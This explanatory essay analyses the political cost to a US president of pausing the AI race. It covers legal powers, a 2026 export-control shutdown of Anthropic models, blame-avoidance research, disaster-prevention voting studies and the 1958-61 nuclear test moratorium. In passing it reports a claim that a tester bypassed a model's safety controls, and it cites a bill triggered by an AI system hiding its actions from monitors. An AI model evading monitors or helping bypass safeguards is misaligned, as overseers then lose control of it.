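# The domestic political cost of ordering a pause in a technology race

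## What does it mean for a leader to pause in a technology race, and who can make them pay?

Suppose officials tell an American president that a leading AI company's next system has failed a safety test. A Chinese company is building something similar and shows no sign of stopping. The president can let the American work continue, or order a halt and risk the Chinese company getting there first. Everyone would notice if the Chinese company won, but no one would see a disaster that the halt prevented. The domestic political cost of a pause is whatever people at home can do to punish a leader who orders one.

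People tend to confuse three questions about a pause. The first is whether it would be wise, which depends on how dangerous the system is and what the delay would achieve. The second is whether a leader can order it, given the law and the people who would resist. The third is whether the order would survive the first bad headline, the next election and the next president. Someone can think a pause wise and still expect it to collapse within a month. Domestic politics affects the second and third questions but has little to do with the first.

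### Races and pauses

A technology race is a contest in which rival states each try to reach a capability first and fear the consequences of coming second. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons and the missiles to carry them. Two countries that both build fast trains are not racing in this sense, because the slower one loses very little.

In the AI race, the goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. No agreed test marks the point at which a system qualifies, so it is hard to draft an order to stop short of it. Some bills in Congress instead use the term "superintelligence", meaning AI well beyond human ability. The companies that build the most capable models are called frontier labs. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, says in *The Trump Administration Has Created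 a De Facto Licensing System* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly lead the American labs, and it counts DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the Chinese developers. It also notes that "frontier" is a moving benchmark that covers any model matching or beating today's best.

A pause is a government-ordered stop to developing or testing a technology, either for a set time or until a condition is met. This definition excludes a company that holds back its own model and a government that writes safety rules but lets the work continue under them. A moratorium is a declared suspension of an activity, usually without a treaty.

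Pauses differ in what they require of the rival. A unilateral pause, in which a leader stops alone, is the quickest to order but leaves the leader most exposed, because every advance the rival makes in the meantime counts against them. A reciprocal pause lasts only while the rival also stops, so the leader must be able to monitor the rival and be ready to restart. A negotiated pause is set by agreement and takes the longest to arrange. If the agreement is a treaty, an American president needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. A single pause can take all three forms in turn if a leader stops alone, the rival follows, and diplomats then write down what both sides are already doing.

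### Whose project is it?

During the Cold War, the American government owned the bombs, paid the laboratories and ran the test sites. A president who wanted to stop the tests could order the agencies in charge to stop them, and no company had a claim to continue. Congress controls this kind of project mainly through its funding. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who wants to cancel spending that Congress has voted must ask Congress to agree, and must release the money if it has not done so within 45 days of session. So a president can call off a test immediately but cannot cut off money for a programme that Congress wants to fund. Because the leader commands the project directly, nobody else can be blamed for the decision to pause it.

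Private companies develop frontier AI in the United States, so a president needs a statute to order a pause, and the order falls on companies with shareholders, customers and lawyers. Private ownership also lets a reluctant leader leave the decision to the companies. When the heads of several frontier labs called for a slower pace in September 2026, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, answered that they were free to slow themselves down. House Speaker Mike Johnson repeated the argument, as Basu reported in *Washington's AI paralysis* (2026). This is a weak answer to the labs' problem, since a lab that slows down alone risks losing its customers to the others, but it is politically comfortable because nobody in government has to order a pause.

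### What the law lets a president do

In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI surveyed the powers that a president already has over private AI companies. Its memorandum, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, concluded that these powers could not support a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models. The president has only a collection of partial powers, which later legal commentary has mostly interpreted more narrowly.

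| Power | What a president could try | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Steer scarce chips to labs that meet safety conditions, or order the other labs to put different work first | Presidents have barely used this part of the act since the Korean War, and never to stop a technology |
| Export controls | Require a licence before a lab gives foreigners a model | Using a model over the internet may not count as an export |
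| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Block dealings with foreign countries or nationals | The emergency must come largely from abroad, and "informational materials" are exempt |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Close or seize computers and data centres in a war or national emergency | No president has used it, and courts may not accept that it covers AI |
| Conditions on federal contracts | Demand safety steps from any lab that sells to the government | A lab can give up the contracts |

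The Defense Production Act of 1950, the law politicians usually turn to, lets a president direct private industry in the name of national defence. Trump maintained in September 2026 that this act and other national security laws were enough to rein in AI. Experts replied that nobody had tried such laws on frontier models, according to *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026). The act was also due to expire that December unless Congress renewed it.

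The core powers of the Defense Production Act are meant to increase production, so using them to order a pause would reverse their purpose. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) examined the opposite kind of demand, a Pentagon threat to make Anthropic supply its models on military terms. He concluded that the further a demand strays from priority access to an existing product, the harder it is to defend in court. Judges have grown suspicious of vast powers drawn from vague wording, and the Supreme Court had recently struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs on that ground. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, doubted that a president could even force labs to submit a model for vetting before release. If they are right, it would be harder still for a president to force labs to stop training.

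Section 708, a milder clause of the act, might matter more. It lets companies make voluntary agreements with the president's approval and protects them from antitrust suits when they do. LawAI says these could include an agreement to pause or to set a pace for larger training runs. That requires willing labs, and there were more of them in September 2026 than when the memorandum came out.

Export controls have already led one company to shut off its AI models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from every foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it turned both models off for everyone (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The halt lasted 18 days, until the department lifted the restrictions on June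 30 (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

This is the closest case so far to the scenario of the president and the failed test, and the two sides disagreed about whether the model had failed. Sacks said that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safety controls in a way that amounted to a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the tester had found a narrow trick that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, all of which other public models could also find.

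The legal basis was weak too. Letters of this kind are routinely used to block chip sales to China, but *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, published by Just Security, called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Rozenshtein thought the authority plausible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful. Someone who types a question and reads the reply never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, so it is hard to claim that Anthropic has "released" its technology to that person. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23 with much the same argument.

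Even on the government's reading, the order covered use but not development. American staff could have kept training the next model throughout, so although the order halted use quickly, it did not pause the race.

It also affected OpenAI, which two weeks later limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and held the broad launch until officials approved it in July. The Center for American Progress describes the result as licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. A president can evidently get a delay of some weeks by asking, when the company has just watched a competitor lose its best products. Asking might not work for a year-long halt, because the longer a halt lasts, the more a lab has to gain by going to court.

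A general stop to training therefore needs Congress, and the bills of 2026 show how much Congress would have to settle. One House bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a large AI company to shut a system down, with fines of up to $20 million for each day the company disobeyed. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, which would not suspend the order, and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. But the power would apply only after an incident, such as a system hiding its actions from its monitors or causing ten deaths. The bill excludes anything that happens in "structured testing", so a president could not use it in response to a failed safety test.

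Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further with legislation that would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet department to police the industry, as Barrett reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Basu reports that they also want to pause advanced AI development, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violators.

### Who can make a leader pay

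Voters are the most obvious group that can punish a leader for a pause, but also the slowest, because they have to wait for an election. An American president in a second term will not face them again, so the punishment falls on the party's other candidates. Chris McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash*, predicts that AI will be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election. He thinks neither near-zero regulation nor "a draconian pause" can survive public opinion. He argues the point about regulation at length, but supports the claim about a pause with little more than the remark that Americans will not accept a military that has lost its technological edge.

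A leader's own party can act sooner, by declining to defend the order, withholding votes on other business, or backing a challenger. It is hard to predict which side its members would take on AI. Within the Republican Party in 2026, Sacks campaigned against almost any federal role, while Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's movement urged the president to make testing of advanced models mandatory. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, said in September that "we must slow down development".

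Congress has the most ways to punish a president who orders a pause. It can hold hearings, cut funds, reject a treaty, or let a law like the Defense Production Act lapse. It can also pass a statute to end the pause, though the president can veto that, and an override takes two-thirds of both houses. Trump, who refused in September 2026 to slow AI down, could likewise have vetoed a pause that Congress wanted. A pause written into law is therefore hard to pass and hard to repeal. Congress usually does nothing. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Senator Mark Warner said in ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

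Military leaders cannot overrule a president, but they can tell Congress under oath that a halt endangers the country, and they can leak to the press. The Pentagon is also an AI customer. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days, and in February he threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act against Anthropic when the company would not drop its bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. That dispute was about how the models could be used, not about a pause, but a department that fought this hard over contract terms seems unlikely to accept a halt in development without objecting.

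Donors and industry have the quickest access. In May 2026 Trump was about to sign an order creating a voluntary process for the government to test frontier models before release. The draft expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some of the invited executives were already flying in. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks had phoned the president that morning to warn that the scheme could turn into licensing and give China the lead. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk had also spoken to Trump.

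Trump still signed an order on June 2 after the calls. But the draft had proposed a 90-day window before release, and the signed version allowed up to a month, as ABC News noted in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). If a few calls could shorten a voluntary review that much, a compulsory pause would face much more pressure. But the industry no longer lobbies as one group, and by September Musk was among those asking for more government oversight.

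The last is the leader's successor, who can reverse the order. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to make AI companies report on their training runs and safety tests. Trump rescinded that order soon after he returned to office in 2025, and a few months later his Commerce Department withdrew Biden's export rule on model weights. Neither step needed a vote in Congress. A new president could reverse a pause made by executive order in the same way, and rival governments would know that it might not outlast the next election.

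How much these people can hurt a leader depends partly on the leader's existing reputation. A hawk is a politician known for favouring confrontation with a rival, and a dove is one known for favouring compromise. A leader's decision may not match that reputation. Trump, for example, had promised to do whatever it took to lead the world in AI, but his administration then took two of the country's most powerful models offline for 18 days. The Center for American Progress, a critic of Trump, objected to the secrecy and the risk of favouritism but conceded that the action itself "may have been legitimate".

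## Why might voters punish a lost race more than they reward an averted disaster?

In the earlier example, the president with the failed safety test can pause or race on, and the system would either cause a disaster or prove harmless. Two of these four outcomes look identical to voters, because after a pause they can't see whether the system would have caused a disaster.

| | Racing on would have caused a disaster | Racing on would have been harmless |
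|---|---|---|
| The leader pauses | No disaster happens, and the rival may pull ahead | No disaster happens, and the rival may pull ahead |
| The leader races on | Everyone sees the disaster | No disaster happens, and the country keeps its place |

Voters cannot tell whether a pause saved thousands of lives or wasted a year, but they can see how far the rival got in the meantime, so they will tend to judge the leader on that. This produces a blame asymmetry, in which a leader loses more support over a visible defeat than they gain for averting a disaster voters never saw.

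Voters might still learn what the pause averted if the rival carries on and has the accident itself. The leader who paused would then look wise, provided the damage stayed abroad.

### Where the asymmetry comes from

One reason is that a rival's lead gives a leader's political opponents something to point to, while an averted disaster does not. In a debate, they can cite the rival's products, test scores or weapons. The lead does not even have to be real, as the American scare over a "missile gap" showed before the 1960 election.

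A lost race is also easier to attribute to the president than an averted disaster. Even voters who believe that a disaster was about to happen may credit luck or the engineers who found the fault. But the president clearly ordered the pause, so if the rival then takes the lead, opponents will blame that decision, even if the rival would have taken the lead anyway.

The harms of a pause can also come long before its benefit. They start at once and grow with each advance the rival makes. The disaster might have been ten years off, in which case the benefit arrives under another president, who is unlikely to credit the one who ordered the pause.

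R. Kent Weaver's *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) is the classic general account of how politicians respond to incentives like these. Weaver, a political scientist, argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters have a "negativity bias" and react more strongly to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore keep awkward issues off the agenda, find scapegoats, switch to whichever side is winning, or push difficult decisions onto others. Sacks did the last of these when he told the AI labs that they were free to slow themselves down.

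Opponents have a matching incentive to assign blame. In *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (2013), Weaver argued that negative messages appeal to politicians because such messages get more attention, and that the usual result is stalemate.

Negativity bias alone does not push a leader to race, because a disaster is also a loss, and probably a much bigger one than second place. A leader who dreads blame has reason to fear both, so the choice depends on how likely each loss is, how soon it would come and whether voters would connect it to the leader.

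### A worked example

Suppose a leader who cares only about votes is deciding whether to pause or race on. Let *p* be the chance that racing on brings a disaster before the next election, and *B* the votes lost if it does. Let *q* be the chance that the rival visibly leads after a pause, and *L* the votes lost if it does. Let *G* be the credit voters would give for averting the disaster if they knew all about it, and *a* the share of that credit the leader receives.

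A leader who races on expects to lose *pB*. A leader who pauses expects to lose *qL* and to win back *paG*. Pausing is the better bet when *pB* is greater than *qL* − *paG*, which rearranges to:

*p*(*B* + *aG*) > *qL*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a disaster would lose the leader 40 points of the vote, and that full credit for averting it would gain 20, of which the leader receives only a twentieth, or 1 point. Suppose also that pausing gives the rival an even chance of taking a visible lead, which would lose the leader 8 points. If *p* is the chance of disaster without a pause, pausing gains the leader 41*p* points on average and loses 4, so it helps the leader when *p* exceeds about 10%. Real vote swings are usually far smaller than 40 points, but the threshold would be the same if every vote effect were a tenth as large, because it depends only on their ratios.

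Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter most.

| Assumption changed | Chance of disaster needed before pausing pays |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Voters give full credit for the averted disaster | 7% |
| The rival has only a 10% chance of a visible lead | 2% |
| The pause prevents only half of the disasters | 20% |
| A disaster would cost the leader 10 points instead of 40 | 36% |
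| The disaster would come after the leader's term | No chance is high enough |

Credit matters little when the disaster is close. Raising the leader's share of the credit from a twentieth to the whole lowers the threshold only from 10% to 7%, because the threshold depends mostly on the leader's fear of being blamed for the disaster.

If the disaster would come after the leader has left office, *B* drops out, and the leader weighs only the credit for averting it against the risk of a lost race. In the example, that credit is worth at most one point even if the disaster was certain, while the expected loss is four. Even with a certain disaster, the leader would need to receive more than a fifth of the full credit for a pause to benefit them politically.

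The formula leaves a lot out. Leaders care about their place in history and may also care about people's lives. Parties outlast presidents, so the leader's party would still take some of the blame for a later disaster. Strictly, *q* should also count only how much the pause raises the chance of a rival taking the lead, since that could happen without a pause.

### Evidence from floods and storms

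No election data exist on AI pauses, so the closest substitute is evidence from natural disasters, where governments can spend money before or after the damage.

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 in about 3,100 American counties with records of federal spending and disaster damage. They counted payments such as compensation for lost crops as relief, and work such as flood control and earthquake planning as preparedness. Their regression compared each county with itself over time, removed national swings in each election year, and controlled for the county's disaster damage and previous vote.

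When disaster relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, at a cost of roughly $27,000 per extra vote. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness spending prevented about $7 of damage within a single four-year election cycle, and about $15 once they added later years and allowed for interest and depreciation. Relief spending did not reduce later damage. The $15 is an average over past projects, and the next dollar would probably save less because governments tend to fund the most urgent work first, but voters were still ignoring a very large return.

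Federal spending shifted toward what voters rewarded. Relief spending rose from $5 per person in the three years before the 1988 election to $68 in the three years before the 2004 election. Preparedness spending fell from $1.41 to $0.53, excluding firefighting grants that mostly served counter-terrorism.

The pattern is similar in France. Morvan and Paty (2024), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, studied mayors who sought re-election between 2008 and 2020. Prevention plans reduced the harm disasters did to town budgets, but voters did not reward the mayors for the plans.

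The two studies differ on how much a disaster itself hurts the people in charge. French mayors were significantly less likely to win re-election after a disaster, but in the American counties, damage had no clear effect on the presidential vote. This difference matters for *B*, which largely determines the result of the worked example. If voters treated an AI disaster like a hurricane and judged a president mainly on the response, the president would have much less to fear from continuing the race.

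Healy and Malhotra also tested several explanations for the missing reward, and the results do not clearly support visibility, attribution or timing. If voters were crediting the wrong president, projects that began and ended within one term should have earned more votes, but they did not. Spending in the final year before an election had about the same effect as earlier spending, and voters ignored large projects as well as small ones. The clearest pattern was that voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals but not relief that served a whole community, such as clearing debris.

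Some of these tests are weaker evidence about a pause than they first appear. They examined when the government spent the money, not when the benefit arrived, which is the problem with a pause. A levee completed within one term may not face a serious flood for thirty years. Healy and Malhotra also had no measure of news coverage, so they could not test visibility properly. The finding about direct payments should worry a leader more, because people could see cleared streets and still did not reward them with votes. Nobody would get a cheque for an averted AI disaster, so better publicity alone might not be enough.

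Sensible voters could behave much like the myopic ones Healy and Malhotra describe. In *Preventing Prevention* (2019), Gailmard and Patty model voters who do not know politicians' motives. These voters are fully rational and certain that incumbents spend too little on prevention, yet they re-elect them at very high rates and would punish one who spent more. Similarly, a voter who cannot check how dangerous an AI system is may suspect that the president ordered a pause as a favour to a company that benefits from it.

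*Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023) gives another reason not to blame voters' stupidity. Voters can learn about an incumbent from how a disaster unfolds, so it can change their votes even if they do not hold the incumbent responsible for it. A successful pause gives them no such information. If that is right, more patience would not solve the problem, because voters would still have no evidence that the danger had been real.

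### Voters say they want prevention

Surveys, by contrast, show strong support for disaster prevention. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short asked 2,932 American adults in 2021 whether government should put prevention or relief first. Prevention won 69% to 20%, and had majority support even among Trump voters and people with little trust in government. A second survey in 2023, after the Covid-19 pandemic had faded from the news, found the same preference.

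They also asked people how likely they would be to re-elect an imaginary governor, and told them that extra spending meant higher taxes and cuts elsewhere. A governor who raised prevention spending gained 3.3 times as much support as one who raised relief spending. The share who said they would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, an earlier survey, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino stressed that this was significantly below half and presented their work as an explanation of public opposition to long-term investment, while Gilens and colleagues count the same figure as mass support. Gilens and colleagues have the stronger argument, because federal authorities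 spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010, so a nearly even split would be an enormous shift towards prevention.

Bechtel and Mannino also tested whether information changes minds. They told one randomly chosen group that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, from $100 billion to $7 billion. That group allocated an average of almost $50 million to preparedness, compared with about $44 million among people who weren't told this. Democrats and Republicans responded similarly. The effect is real but modest, given that the group had just heard about a 93% saving. People who had lived through disasters did not favor preparedness more than anyone else.

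A more recent experiment, *Prevention or relief* (2026), described an imaginary town threatened by flooding. The American participants did not support relief more than prevention, and they preferred prevention when the townspeople did not cooperate with the government.

Politicians may be misreading the public. In *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) surveyed state legislators and ordinary Americans. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but the legislators reported being less responsive to attentive voters' wishes on preparedness. A president could make the same mistake and abandon a pause that voters would have tolerated.

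The surveys contradict the election returns less than they seem to. A researcher tells the respondent exactly what the governor did, while most voters in a real election have never heard of the flood-control grant. In the formula's terms, the surveys measure something close to *G*, the credit that informed voters would give, and the returns measure *aG*, the part that reaches the incumbent. Gilens and colleagues accept this limit, concluding that voters reward prevention more than relief at least when both are "equally observable and salient".

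Referendums fit this reading because they present the policy directly to voters. Gilens and colleagues found eleven state referendums on disaster preparedness that legislatures had put on general election ballots between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved nine of them, a slightly higher rate than for such referendums in general. The sample is small, but it gives little sign that voters are hostile to prevention.

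A government may also be able to raise its share of the credit. In the late 1990s, the Federal Emergency Management Agency's (FEMA) Project Impact gave 57 communities grants for preparedness and involved local businesses and leaders. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the change in the Democratic vote was 1.9 points more favourable to the party in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra consider this only suggestive, since the counties may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration cancelled the programme on the day of the 2001 Nisqually earthquake in Washington state, where it got some of the credit for limiting the damage.

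In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party*, Short, who co-wrote the 2021 survey, says he thinks a backlash against a prevention project is unlikely if the project is bipartisan, the money is not wasted and officials explain what they are trying to avoid. Bipartisan support would be hard to secure for a pause in AI development.

A pause also carries a risk that none of this research covers, which is that a hostile country gets ahead. The respondents weighed prevention against taxes, other programmes and relief, but a flood involves no rival. Support for flood prevention, like support for slowing AI in an opinion poll, is therefore a poor guide to how people would vote once a rival had visibly taken the lead.

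### When the asymmetry favours caution

In drug regulation, the same asymmetry pushes officials toward caution. A regulator can approve a drug that harms people, or hold up a drug that would have saved them. Patients harmed by an approved drug can be identified and may sue, and Congress may hold hearings about them. Patients who die during a delay usually never learn that a better treatment was coming. A regulator who wants to avoid blame will therefore be slow, and critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have complained about this for decades. Officials in a technology race face the opposite pressure because stopping is the more visible mistake, at least until a disaster happens.

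Officials do occasionally get full credit for averting a disaster. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. The drug was already on sale in Europe, where thousands of women who had taken it in pregnancy gave birth to children with severe deformities. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in 1962. Americans knew what she had saved them from because they could see what the drug had done in Europe. In an AI race, a disaster in the rival country could similarly show voters what a pause had spared them, but only if the harm stayed within that country's borders.

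Pressure can also swing back towards speed when the victims of delay become visible. In 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. These patients knew that they were dying and which drugs they were waiting for, which made them as visible as the victims of a bad approval. The agency introduced quicker routes for drugs against life-threatening diseases.

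A visible AI accident could increase public support for caution. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the American government spent heavily on protecting passenger jets, which Healy and Malhotra mention as an exception to the neglect of prevention and perhaps a case of too much of it. Hurricane Katrina had a similar effect on flood defences. Californians had long ignored warnings about their levees, but in 2006, 64% of voters approved borrowing $4.1 billion for flood control. Concern faded, even in New Orleans. In late 2006, 30% of residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, less than three years after the storm, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern in a survey that worded the question slightly differently. A leader who hoped to use the shock of an accident to build a lasting pause would therefore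 probably have to move quickly.

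## What did pausing nuclear tests cost Eisenhower and Kennedy?

The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 involved a hostile rival, unlike the research on floods and storms. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons for nearly three years, without a treaty or inspectors, until the Soviet Union abruptly started again. In 1963 the two countries signed a treaty that banned only some tests. Neither Dwight Eisenhower, who began the moratorium, nor John F. Kennedy, who was president when it collapsed, seems to have lost much support among voters over it. But Kennedy had to make major policy concessions to get the treaty through the Senate.

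### Why Eisenhower stopped testing

Eisenhower had campaigned against a test pause in 1956, when his Democratic opponent, Adlai Stevenson, proposed that the United States stop testing large hydrogen bombs. Fallout, the radioactive dust from explosions above ground, had alarmed people since 1954, when an American test in the Pacific contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Eisenhower had access to confidential State Department polls, and he stressed that under Stevenson's plan the United States would stop alone. He won 41 states, and most political reporters thought the proposal had hurt Stevenson.

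In *The Politics of Failure*, Graham (1989) reviewed about 60 polls and concluded that the public distinguished between the United States stopping tests alone and all countries stopping by agreement, which Stevenson treated as a single question. In surveys from 1955 and 1956, 80% of Americans said that the United States should not stop its hydrogen bomb tests. But most of that 80% favoured an agreement under which every country stopped. Adding them to the people who would have stopped without one gives 65% in favour of an agreement.

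Gallup found the same split, in results listed by the Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers. In April 1957, 64% wanted the United States to stop testing if all other nations did. A year later, when Gallup asked without mentioning other countries, 60% opposed stopping.

Foreign opinion pushed Eisenhower towards a halt. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his National Security Council in 1954 (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). The pressure grew in March 1958, when the Soviet Union announced a halt to its own tests just after finishing an unusually intense series. In his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1958), Eisenhower complained that the promise came in bold headlines and the exceptions in small type. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, still worried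 that the United States would end up in "moral isolation" if it kept testing.

Eisenhower's scientific advisers told him that a halt would be fairly safe. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe reported in March 1958 that the United States should be ahead in nearly every weight class of weapon by the end of the year, so a ban would preserve an American lead. That summer, American, British and Soviet experts met in Geneva and agreed that about 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

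Eisenhower made his offer the day after the experts finished, in his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts Proposing Negotiations* (1958). The United States would stop testing for one year from the start of negotiations, which he set for October 31, unless the Soviet Union resumed. After that he would renew the halt a year at a time, but only if an inspection system was working and talks on wider arms control were making progress. Because the pause was reciprocal and had an expiry date, Eisenhower could end it without admitting that he had changed his mind.

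All three nuclear powers rushed through a last round of tests in the autumn of 1958. Eisenhower pointed out in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that the Soviet Union was still testing in early November, after the talks had opened, but he did not resume US tests. Time reported that in August 1959 he extended the halt by two months over the objections of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency that built the bombs.

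Inspection never began and the talks stalled, so under his own conditions Eisenhower should have resumed testing. Instead he let the moratorium expire but still did not test. His *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) declared the United States free to test from the end of December but promised to give notice first, which he never did. Testing stopped for 34 months in all, although the official moratorium ended after 14.

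### The case against the halt

The people who made the weapons were the most determined opponents of the pause. Edward Teller, the physicist who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, wanted John McCone, the new chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), to lobby Eisenhower before the announcement. McCone did not want a confrontation, so he asked his predecessor, Lewis Strauss, to go instead. Strauss saw the halt as a triumph for the Russians and for the Democrats. Eisenhower answered that the AEC's policy "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future".

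They argued partly that a pause would slow weapons development. AEC scientists had already talked Eisenhower out of a halt in 1957 by telling him they needed more tests to develop a "clean" bomb with less fallout and better battlefield weapons for Europe. Livermore was especially keen on small weapons. Bethe replied that small weapons could be improved but said this hardly mattered, because the United States already had weapons of "every type in every yield".

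Teller's other argument, that the Soviet Union could test in secret, was harder to answer. He said that a country could muffle an underground explosion so that distant instruments would record a much smaller one. Carson Mark of Los Alamos, the other main weapons laboratory, disagreed, but new data soon seemed to support Teller. After a series of American underground tests in late 1958, the Air Force office that tracked foreign explosions reported that it was much harder to tell a test from an earthquake than the Geneva experts had believed.

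The office had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes happen in the Soviet Union, but Burr and Montford explain that the work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years. In the meantime, American negotiators had to tell the Soviet side that the agreed science no longer held, which Dulles feared would look like a breach of faith. Eisenhower had also learned that Bethe's optimism about detection was based on a single test series, and became more reluctant to overrule the AEC.

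The criticism had spread beyond the laboratories by 1959. *Fortune* and *U.S. News & World Report* attacked the moratorium. Nelson Rockefeller, a contender for the next Republican nomination, called for underground tests, and former president Harry Truman, a Democrat, agreed. This was especially dangerous for Eisenhower's successor, because the critics came from both parties and wanted something most voters already supported.

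### The Soviet Union resumes

Kennedy came into office wanting a test ban, though Eisenhower, the Pentagon and the laboratories had all advised him to resume testing. He authorised preparations but gave no order to test. The public had briefly turned against testing during the moratorium, at least in one Minnesota poll from March 1960, but Graham found that majorities again supported renewed tests by the first half of 1961.

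On September 1, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union exploded a nuclear bomb in the atmosphere. It set off about 50 in 60 days. Opponents of the moratorium had warned for three years about hidden underground tests, but the Soviet Union resumed testing openly. They were right, however, that it could use a halt to get ready, because so many tests in so short a time required preparation.

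Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered a ban on atmospheric tests, which the Soviet Union rejected. Graham calls the offer purely a public diplomacy move. Kennedy ordered underground tests, which began in mid-September, and 89% approved in a Minnesota poll that month. The United States carried out 20 of these tests in six months.

Kennedy held out longer against atmospheric tests, which would produce fallout. In November 1961, more people opposed these tests than supported them. By March 1962, at least 60% supported them, and Kennedy gave way that spring.

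Graham blames the moratorium for this. He argues that Eisenhower and Kennedy kept up a halt that most Americans did not want, which left Kennedy too weak to resist when the Pentagon asked for more. That may be part of it, but 50 Soviet explosions seem enough to explain the change alone. Kennedy also delayed atmospheric tests for more than half a year while the Soviets were far ahead in the number of tests, which suggests he still had some ability to resist.

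The Soviet Union had broken no treaty, and 20 months earlier Eisenhower had declared the United States free to test. Opponents of arms control still used the episode to support their case. When Kennedy brought a treaty to the Senate in 1963, Teller testified that Khrushchev had refused to sign in 1960 and was willing now only because he had learned what he needed to know from the "magnificent test series" of 1961 and 1962. Teller thought there was a good chance that those tests had given the Soviet Union a "decisive lead". He also warned that it could abandon a treaty in a day and set off hundreds of bombs within the week, while the United States would need three months to begin useful tests.

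### The treaty campaign of 1963

Kennedy wanted to ban all tests. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made the American and Soviet governments more eager for a deal, but they could not agree on inspections. Khrushchev offered two or three a year on Soviet soil. The Americans had been asking for eight to ten, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six.

The Senate was at least as big an obstacle. A private count in May 1963 found a complete ban ten votes short of the two-thirds it needed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had argued in April that the United States had to test "in all environments" to keep its superiority. Miller (1984) says in *Politics over Promise* that Kennedy settled for less than a complete ban because he could not win over the Chiefs and did not think he could win the Senate without them. So even if Khrushchev had accepted six inspections,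 a complete ban would probably have failed in the Senate.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which negotiators finished in Moscow on July 25, banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It still allowed underground tests, which were the hardest to detect and the ones the laboratories most wanted to keep. Kennedy had kept Congress out of the negotiations, but he was careful about who attended the signing in Moscow, sending senators and refusing to let Stevenson go.

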